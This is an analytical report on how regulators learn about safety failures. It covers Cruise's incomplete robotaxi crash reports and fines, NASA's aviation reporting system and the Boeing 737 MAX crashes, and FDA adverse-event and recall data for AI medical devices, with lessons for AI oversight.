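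A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report to NHTSA. The deputy general counsel, who did know, was one of the two people who had to approve it. On the form, NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the edits concerned smaller matters, such as changing "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her. Before the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring to her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA there were no updates. No lawyer reviewed the filing. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November, after pressure from General Motors.

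Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm was working for Cruise and its parent and did not interview the regulators, so its view of motive deserves some caution. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video before filing the incomplete report, which strongly supports the firm's conclusion. But several people had heard that a Cruise employee was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a federal charge that included intent to influence the investigation, though companies also accept charges to avoid a trial.

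### The suspension and the recall

On 3 October Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". On 16 October NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, but Cruise kept them running. The investigation started with four incidents, two from Cruise's crash reports and two from videos posted by members of the public.

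The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour after the crash and Cruise's failure to disclose it. To get the permits back, Cruise had to supply a root-cause analysis, show what it had changed and how it had tested the changes, and explain why it had not shared complete information at first. It could still test cars in California with a human safety driver.

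Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, and on 2 November it recalled the software in all 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated, from a search of old driving data and simulations, that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so ordinary road testing was unlikely to reveal the fault.

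As a remedy, Cruise updated the part of the software that detects a collision and chooses the response. It reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was after hitting the woman. The company did not disclose whether it had retrained a network or rewritten a rule. It also did not mention the map error or say whether its cars could now detect a person underneath them, an improvement its engineers had discussed on 3 October.

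Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless ones before they returned to service. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of the business, and no Cruise cars were operating on public roads by then (Reuters, 2025). No public record shows how the fix performed in driverless service.

### What the omission cost

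The fines came between eight and thirteen months after the crash.

| Authority | Date | What it punished | Fine | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Unsafe behaviour after a crash, and the omission | None | No driverless cars until Cruise proves it has corrected both |
| CPUC | June 2024 | 15 days of incomplete information | $112,500 | Collision reports |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Two incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million | Two years of reporting and meetings |
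| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | A false report | $500,000 | Three years of supervised compliance |

Fortune (2023) put the CPUC's potential fine at around $1.5 million. Cruise offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days before it gave the full details. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, $112,500 in total, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum the commission could impose. A daily fine gives a company a reason to correct its report quickly, but at this rate a year's delay would cost only about $2.7 million. The commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024), and NBC Bay Area reported that it kept Cruise's passenger permit suspended.

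The federal terms were more demanding than the fine. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to submit a plan for better crash reporting and to report every 90 days on its mileage, significant software updates and the benchmarks it used to decide whether its cars were safe enough. Cruise also had to list known traffic violations, including those that drew no ticket, whereas the Standing General Order covers only crashes. The report on the October crash was not Cruise's only incomplete one. The company had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes.

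The order would have given NHTSA regular reports on the changes Cruise made to its software, though it did not tell Cruise to change how its cars drove. It barely had time to work, because the first report on software updates was due in late December 2024, the month General Motors announced that it would stop funding robotaxis.

Prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, but agreed not to pursue the charge if the company kept to the terms of their agreement for three years. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024) lists the reasons for leniency: Cruise had cooperated, published the findings of its internal investigation, and ensured that the employees it held responsible had left the company.

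The three fines total about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman roughly $8 million in a settlement, nearly four times as much.

### Whether losing the permit did what the fines could not

The order of events supports this reading, at least for the fix. Cruise's leaders declined to ground the fleet when their engineers suggested it, and they kept it running after NHTSA opened an investigation. They stopped it two days after the DMV acted. The recall followed within another week, about seven months before the first fine, so the fines cannot have prompted the software update. Fear of a fine might have prompted it, but Cruise was then facing a loss of business far larger than any of these penalties.

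In its recall report, Cruise attributed the pause to the DMV's decision, the results of its own risk review and a wish to improve public trust. Cruise finished searching its driving data and running simulations on 23 October, the day before the suspension, but did not settle on its risk estimate until 26 October. Since this work was under way before the DMV acted, Cruise might have recalled the software anyway, though it probably would not have stopped its cars in states that had not suspended it.

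Cruise could settle an offence by paying a fine, but to end the suspension and return to California's streets it had to show the DMV what it had changed and how it had tested the change. The DMV would have required the same of a company that reported honestly but whose cars drove badly. In the Waymo case, California restricted freeway driving solely because of how the cars behaved.

Nobody can tell how much of the suspension was due to the crash and how much to the omission. At a meeting on 16 October, angry DMV officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and a highway patrol official later told Cruise that they felt "punked". A candid briefing on 3 October might have led to a narrower restriction or an earlier one.

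### Why General Motors left

General Motors kept Cruise going for more than a year after the suspension. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reports that Cruise was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas by September 2024. According to an EVMagz headline, General Motors was putting another $850 million into the resumed testing. If that figure is right, General Motors was prepared to spend about 400 times the total fines to get Cruise's cars back on the road.

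Bloomberg (2025) reported that General Motors cited heavy development costs when it gave up that December. The company planned to absorb Cruise and keep working on self-driving for later models. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, and the unit was losing money. The costs and losses were good commercial reasons, and they existed before the crash.

The crash made them worse. Cruise had been planning to expand in San Francisco and other cities, and the suspension put those plans on hold while the engineering bills continued. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors had already scaled back its ambitions by January 2024, after a purge of Cruise's leadership and layoffs of about a quarter of its staff. The incident probably hastened the end of a business that General Motors already found too expensive, so the closure is poor evidence of what a permit suspension does to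 a profitable company, which could afford to wait, repair its software and return. The permit could still have forced the recall, which came a year before General Motors left.

### Punishing a failure and punishing its concealment

Penalizing a company for a failure gives it a reason to prevent the next one, but also a reason to hide the one that just happened. To deter concealment, a penalty has to outweigh the benefit of hiding the failure, and Cruise's fines were too small to do that for any company facing a serious suspension.

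Suppose a company expects that admitting a failure would carry a 50% chance of a suspension costing $100 million. The expected cost of admitting it is $50 million. If the company stays quiet, it expects a 40% chance that the regulator will find out, in which case it would certainly be suspended and also fined $2.1 million. The expected cost of silence is about $41 million. The fine would have to exceed $25 million to make admitting the failure cheaper. The regulator could instead be more lenient with companies that come forward, as aviation regulators are with people who report honestly. If an admission carried only a 40% chance of suspension, it would be slightly cheaper than silence even with the small fine. But leniency also weakens the company's reason to prevent failures.

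Nothing in Quinn Emanuel's findings suggests that anyone at Cruise did this calculation. The paralegal lacked the facts and the lawyers did not check the report, and a company can solve both problems with better procedures. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior safety officer or engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every crash report. The penalties for the omission also encouraged better reporting procedures, since they mostly affected the people who write to regulators. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left. The engineers who build and train the driving software had reported the dragging within hours.

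Cruise was more open about another fault, which sometimes made its cars brake hard without warning. During NHTSA's investigation, the company met the agency in February and May 2024 to demonstrate updated software, as Smart Cities Dive reported, and NHTSA gathered information from five other operators and analysed 7,632 hard-braking events. The updates improved how the cars perceived their surroundings, predicted what others would do and planned their own movements, a wider repair than the one after the crash. According to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* (2024), NHTSA closed the case after Cruise recalled all 1,194 robotaxis and its data showed fewer such incidents. The agency could check the fix before closing the case, but it relied partly on Cruise's own data. A regulator that relies on a company's data has good reason to punish a false report more severely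 than the fault it describes.

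## Aviation: confidential reports, independent investigation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also rely on reports from other people. For half a century, the United States has encouraged pilots to report honestly by promising them leniency. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Waymo school bus violation, looks for the causes of crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, can order airlines to fix an aircraft type or stop flying it.

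In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. Nine days later the FAA issued a binding order about the danger, but the order left the faulty software in place. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### Confidential reports to NASA

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew reported a dangerous incident to their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). That December TWA Flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA launched a reporting program the next spring and soon asked NASA to run it. The FAA "recognized that its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the program, according to a statement in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

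The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. It accepts reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who notices a hazard. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. Staff group reports about the same event and may phone a reporter for details. They return the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, then remove all identifying details and destroy the original. If a report describes a serious hazard, they send an anonymous alert to whoever can fix it. Selected reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter prints extracts.

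Reporters also get limited immunity, on terms set out in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA will not use a protected report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified.
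- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have become aware of it.

Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA forwards both to the FAA with the names attached, and also sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the NTSB. The waiver therefore mostly covers honest mistakes and near misses.

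The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 every working day, compared with about 400 a month in its early years. The growth does not mean flying has become more dangerous, because airlines can now forward reports from their own internal programs, and the total also depends on how much people fly. Reports fell to 65,656 in 2020, during the pandemic.

One report from 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting for clearance, near a navigation beacon called Gipper. After NASA's analysts sent out a notice, an FAA charting office found that the pilots' high-altitude chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the pattern. The office alerted the Chicago control centre and said it expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. In another case that year, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted "X" after a report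 about confusing taxiway markings.

NASA cannot order such fixes and depends on the recipients of its alerts to act. It had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 280 reports. An older InvestigateWest article reported that staff fully processed only about 20% of reports because funding had been flat since 1997. Aircraft manufacturers also seem to have little interest in the system. Between 2014 and 2023, NASA's staff searched the database 58 times for the FAA, 43 times for airlines and once for an aircraft manufacturer, although manufacturers can also search the public database themselves.

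### Accident investigations and airworthiness directives

After a crash, the NTSB determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or force the FAA to adopt its recommendations. Because it is independent of the FAA, it can criticise the regulator's decisions. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes witnesses more willing to speak. The board still needs the manufacturer's help, and Boeing's engineers take part in investigations of Boeing aircraft because few others understand the systems well enough.

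When an American-built aircraft crashes abroad, the country where it crashed normally leads the investigation. Indonesia led the investigation of the 2018 crash, with the NTSB assisting (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). The Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report without analysis after a month and the final report after a year. A regulator can't wait that long to decide whether the rest of the fleet is safe.

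The FAA acts on such dangers by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft type. A directive may require an inspection, a new part, different software or only a new page in the flight manual. Nobody may fly an aircraft that does not comply. This makes a directive stronger than a car recall, which owners can ignore. The FAA normally asks for public comment first, but in an emergency it can put a directive into effect at once.

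### What Boeing and the FAA knew about the software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single bad reading could activate it. It could push for up to ten seconds and start again five seconds after the pilots countered it.

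*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of what Boeing knew. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but told the committee it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA.

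In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail and did not repeat several of the earlier tests. It also failed to submit certification documents to the FAA about the changes, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The same year, the FAA granted Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. When an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor failed, a colleague wrongly said that MCAS would shut down immediately.

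On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flying a MAX to Jakarta encountered this fault. They regained control by switching off the motor that moves the tail, but Indonesian investigators later found that the crew had left the most important symptoms out of their log entry. The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

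Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told pilots to use an existing checklist for a tail surface that moves by itself, without mentioning MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft because, it later explained, an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive was "clearly insufficient". She argued that the warnings pilots would see differed from those the checklist was written for, and the FAA had not required any training on MCAS.

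Most MAX pilots first learned of MCAS when Boeing described it to airlines on 10 November, after many airlines had asked for information, so they could hardly have reported on it before the crash. That same month, an American captain used NASA's reporting system to complain that the MAX's manual was inadequate.

### The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes

In early December 2018, FAA staff estimated that even with the directive in force, the MAX fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years if Boeing did not fix MCAS. Those crashes would kill more than 2,900 people. A review board in Seattle saw the estimate on 11 December, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying.

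The estimate was for a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and only a few hundred were then in service. If all 4,800 flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, 400 aircraft would have about a 3% chance of a crash in the eight months before July 2019, when the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix. This lower risk may help explain why the agency accepted the wait.

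Both figures depend on a guess that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the risk over those eight months would be about ten times as high, or more than one in four. There was already reason to doubt the guess, because two Lion Air crews had faced the fault and one of them had crashed. The 2012 simulator result, which the FAA apparently did not have, was another reason. One test pilot's slow response does not establish a failure rate, but it would have made it hard to assume that 99 out of 100 airline pilots would do better.

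The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, later told congressional staff that pilots "are part of the system" and that the agency relied on them to act. He said he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. The committee never found out which of the FAA's senior leaders had seen it. In February 2019 Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". Boeing had told American Airlines pilots the previous November that new software might take about six weeks. It still had not arrived in March, and Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAXs in the meantime.

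Boeing and the FAA also reviewed the development of MCAS and concluded that it had broken no rules. In a presentation to the agency in December, Boeing listed gaps in its analysis of sensor failures and called each one compliant. An FAA office reached the same conclusion in a draft dated 8 February 2019.

### The second crash and the grounding

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Within two days China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. On the evening of 12 March the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the plane. The next day Boeing showed FAA officials that the flight paths of the two crashed aircraft were similar, and that a part found at the Ethiopian site was in a position in which MCAS could activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

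Individual engineers in its own Seattle office had wanted to act sooner and recommended a grounding because the accidents looked alike, according to the NZ Herald. One analysis suggested a 25% chance of another crash within 60 days. Newser's *Watchdog* adds that the engineer who did this analysis never finished it, and that managers did not review it, because detailed flight data was lacking. The Transportation Department's inspector general also acknowledged some evidence that the crashes were unrelated.

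The inspector general agreed that the FAA had followed its normal practice of waiting for better data, but called the underlying processes "outdated", according to CNN (2023). Waiting makes sense when a false alarm is very costly and the evidence will arrive soon. But the FAA had already predicted further crashes from a known fault, so it could reasonably have grounded the aircraft until someone showed that the second crash had a different cause.

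### What each response changed

The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. It removed the danger immediately, which the November 2018 directive had failed to do, and prevented airlines from flying the MAX until the FAA approved a fix. The long review also found problems that seemed unrelated to the crashes.

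The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. In November 2020 the FAA required these changes in a new airworthiness directive, along with new wiring and a working alert for when the sensors disagree. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator, an expense that Boeing had designed the MAX to avoid.

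The FAA's check of the redesign was not fully independent. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The original assumption about that reaction time had proved wrong. Europe's regulator did its own review before it let the aircraft return in January 2021.

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading the officials who set pilot training requirements. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met the terms of a settlement. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The total included $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal fine of $243.6 million, about an eightieth of what the grounding cost. Boeing also promised to improve its programme for preventing and detecting fraud,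 but the settlement did not require any change to the aircraft. A jury later acquitted the only employee charged, a former chief technical pilot.

In January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew off a MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. In May, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department made a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion and asked the court to drop the case. @Wicho (2025), in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, reports that the judge granted the request that November although he disagreed with it, and that Boeing has probably escaped trial permanently.

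Civil cases have continued. In August 2026 a victim's widow heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). A jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died in the crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). Shareholders have also accused Boeing of putting profit ahead of safety before the panel blowout, but in July 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*).

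Congress tried to change how the FAA approves new designs. The agency had long let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 gives the FAA more control over which employees do this work and bars managers from interfering with them. It also requires manufacturers to tell the agency about safety-critical systems, including software like MCAS that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The other three responses created no legal duty to disclose such systems in future designs.

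airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms* notes that the act also strengthened staffing in the FAA division that oversees Boeing. A few months after it passed, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* still found it unclear whether the agency could spot the next high-risk problem at the company. The panel blowout three years later was a manufacturing failure, which neither the new MCAS software nor better design disclosure could have prevented.

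### Who should get protection for reporting

A safe harbour is a legal promise of reduced or no punishment for those who report promptly and honestly. Supporters argue that without one, people don't report anything that could lose them their licence, and the regulator learns of a hazard only after a crash. The FAA accepted this argument when it gave the reporting system to NASA. People have filed more than two million reports since then, which is evidence that they will use a protected channel, though it doesn't show how many they would have filed without the protection. Some pilots probably file mainly to protect themselves, but their reports are just as useful for correcting a chart.

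The FAA loses little by waiving the penalty because a pilot controls little of the evidence. Air traffic controllers see the aircraft on radar, recorders store its movements, and a second pilot usually sits in the next seat. If a pilot says nothing, the FAA may well find out anyway, and it can then impose the full penalty. The ten-day limit makes it risky for a pilot to wait and see whether anyone noticed.

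Boeing, by contrast, had the simulator result, the engineers' emails and the test records, which the FAA could not have discovered by watching aircraft fly. A manufacturer with that much control over the evidence can wait until exposure looks likely and then report just in time to claim protection. If it earns billions from a product, a safe harbour could also let it profit from a known fault and escape the penalty. These are good reasons to be wary of proposals to offer AI firms similar protection.

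The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) covers manufacturers that voluntarily disclose an apparent violation. They report to the FAA itself, not to NASA as pilots do. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that, under a similar programme, the FAA can refuse leniency if it doubts that a company is qualified to do its work. This lets the FAA deal with a dangerous company, but it also means that companies can't be sure of leniency when they disclose a violation.

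Boeing might not have disclosed the 2012 simulator result even under a generous safe harbour for violations, because it did not consider the result evidence of one. The FAA's draft review also found no violation. To get such information, a regulator must require companies to disclose test results and design changes that affect safety, whether or not they break a rule, and must penalise companies that withhold them. Leniency can still encourage a company to correct an honest omission quickly.

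Regulators can also protect a company's employees without protecting the company. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, urged Boeing to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. He wrote to the board the following February and got no reply. The committee found no evidence that the problems he described caused either crash, but a regulator would want to know about such problems. After the second crash he wrote to the FAA, which took five months to arrange an interview and did so only after members of Congress publicly pressed it.

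## Medical products: adverse-event reports and AI devices

When a patient has a heart attack a month after starting a new medicine, the doctor usually can't tell whether the medicine caused it. Medical regulators therefore collect reports of *adverse events*, which are harms that follow the use of a product whether or not the product caused them, and search the reports for patterns.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medicines and medical devices, including diagnostic software. The agency has cleared more than 1,300 AI devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. This route does not require a new trial on patients, so the FDA depends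 heavily on what it learns after a device goes on sale.

### How a report reaches the FDA

A drug company has 15 calendar days to report an adverse event that is both serious and missing from the drug's label. It can put other events in periodic summaries. Doctors and patients may report to the company or directly to the FDA, but they usually don't have to.

The rules for devices also cover some failures that hurt nobody. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. If a program misreads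 a scan and a radiologist catches the mistake, the hospital does not have to report it, and the manufacturer may never hear about it.

For years the FDA kept adverse-event reports on drugs in one database and those on devices in another, MAUDE. In March 2026 it launched a single system and planned to move the device reports into it that May. In its briefing *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis notes that companies' reporting duties stayed the same but expects easier access to the reports to bring companies more questions from outsiders.

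### How analysts find a signal

FDA staff read serious reports individually and use software to look for a *signal*, a pairing of product and harm that turns up more often than expected. One simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports about a drug that mention a certain harm, and *b* is the number of its other reports. For all other drugs, *c* and *d* are the same two counts. Suppose 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention liver failure, and 5,000 of the 1,000,000 reports about all other drugs do. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 4.

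Analysts can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people take the drug, but a ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of liver failure. If the drug also caused a rash that drew 1,000 more reports, the ratio would fall to 2, although the risk of liver failure would be the same.

The FDA posts potential safety signals every quarter. Congress dropped a requirement for "bi-weekly screening" in 2016 and told the agency to publish its criteria for posting signals, according to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals*. The FDA is looking into each listed drug and may later decide that no action is needed.

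If the evidence supports the concern, the company may add a warning to the label, and the FDA can require a study. A company may also recall a faulty batch or withdraw the product from sale. These responses differ in how much they change the product, much as fixes to an AI product do. A new warning may change how doctors prescribe a drug, but the drug stays the same. Recalling a device often means repairing it or updating its software while hospitals keep using it.

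### Why report counts cannot give rates

An analyst can't work out how dangerous a product is from adverse-event reports alone, because they contain neither the number of people it harmed nor the number who used it. Many events go unreported, and the share that people report varies with publicity, lawsuits, how new the product is and how diligent its maker is.

A product with fewer adverse-event reports can be more dangerous than one with more. For example, a product with a million users who report one harm in ten would draw 100 reports if it harmed 1,000 people, or one user in 1,000. A product with 100,000 users who report one harm in fifty would draw only 20 reports if it harmed the same number of people, or one user in 100. The second product would be ten times as likely to harm a user.

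Merck developed the painkiller rofecoxib to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, and sold it as Vioxx from 1999. In 2000 a trial called VIGOR compared Vioxx with one of those older drugs, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with arthritis. Heart attacks affected 0.4% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because nobody in it took a placebo. Vioxx stayed on the market, and information about the heart risk was added to its label in 2002.

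A second trial, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. It gave the drug or a placebo to 2,586 people and followed them for up to three years. Forty-six people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 years of patient follow-up. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

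Doctors' reports could hardly have established this. Among a million people with the placebo group's level of risk, about 7,800 would have such an event in a year without taking Vioxx. Taking the drug would add roughly 7,200. A doctor treating one of these 15,000 patients could not tell whether Vioxx had caused the event, and would have little reason to suspect a painkiller when an older person had a heart attack. Reports work better for harms that are rare and distinctive, because even a handful of cases stands out.

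The trial succeeded because the researchers knew how many people took the drug, had a comparable group who did not, and checked everyone for the same events. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to require studies and label changes after approval. Before then, the agency mostly had to negotiate for them.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

To examine how well the device database works for AI, Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse events.

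A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor (275) account for 63% of the 943 reports. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but its own table gives the four most-reported product types only 82%, so the 98% figure cannot be right. The researchers warn against treating either product as unusually bad. Nobody outside the companies knows how often people use each device, and these two makers may be more conscientious about reporting.

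The machine that identifies microbes compares a sample with a library of known profiles, and many of its errors seem to come from gaps in that library. Its maker could use reports of these errors to decide which profiles to add, so this is the study's clearest example of reports that could improve a model's data. But the reports rarely make clear how serious a misidentification was or whether the AI caused it.

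About 91% of the reports describe malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. Two describe deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor. In one case the family later clarified that the death was unrelated, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved. Many of the problems reported as malfunctions of the monitor were user mistakes, such as one man's use of expired test strips. Another report describes a patient who needed urgent treatment after a falsely reassuring result from HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans. The company traced the error to one of its human analysts.

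A low count can make a product seem safer than it is. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The reports also lack much of the basic information. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, 32% lack its date, and 73% do not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The gaps matter more for AI because a model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients or equipment. DarioHealth tried to investigate some complaints but got no reply from the users.

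### What the recalls show

A recall is better evidence of a fault than an adverse-event report, because somebody has decided that the product needs correcting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched for recalls of 950 AI devices and found recalls for 60. They counted a device once for each recall that covered it, which gave 182 recall events. The manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delays or loss of function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards.

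Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no published validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Larger companies may also have more customers to notice a fault and more staff to handle a recall, so their products are not necessarily worse.

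A newer study makes the link between clinical evidence and recalls look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. Companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one, but the gap shrank once the researchers accounted for other differences. Devices with no information about a study then had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

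Whether the product contained hardware mattered more. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Many recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have little to do with the AI. But software is easy to correct without a recall, and Lee and colleagues left out updates that companies did not label as recalls. If a company retrained a faulty model and shipped it as a routine update, their figures would not include that fix. Neither paper describes how companies corrected the faults, so the recall data do not show how often a failure led to retraining.

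Ren and colleagues also searched for adverse-event reports and for the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries. They found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched products by name, so they probably missed some reports and notices. Still, for about half the recalls, there is no sign that the first warning came from public reports. The companies may have found those faults through their own testing or from complaints that never reached a database.

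### Failures that no single case reveals

The FDA built its device reporting system for products such as stents and hip implants. A surgeon can describe how an implant broke, and one report may be enough to start an investigation. But an AI model can fail in ways that can't be seen in any single patient.

Suppose a program for detecting a disease is tested on 1,000 people who have it. It finds 94% of cases in a majority group of 800 and 74% in a minority group of 200, or 90% overall. It misses 48 people in the first group and 52 in the second, and each missed case looks like an ordinary diagnostic error. The program misses minority patients at more than four times the rate, but discovering this requires knowing how many people in each group it diagnosed correctly, and nobody files adverse-event reports about correct diagnoses.

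Babic and colleagues give another example: a program tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, but only 30 have it. The program is badly miscalibrated, yet no individual result is a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease can still be healthy. Performance can also decline as a hospital's patients change. And if doctors find a program useless, they may ignore it, which causes no harm that the law requires anyone to report.

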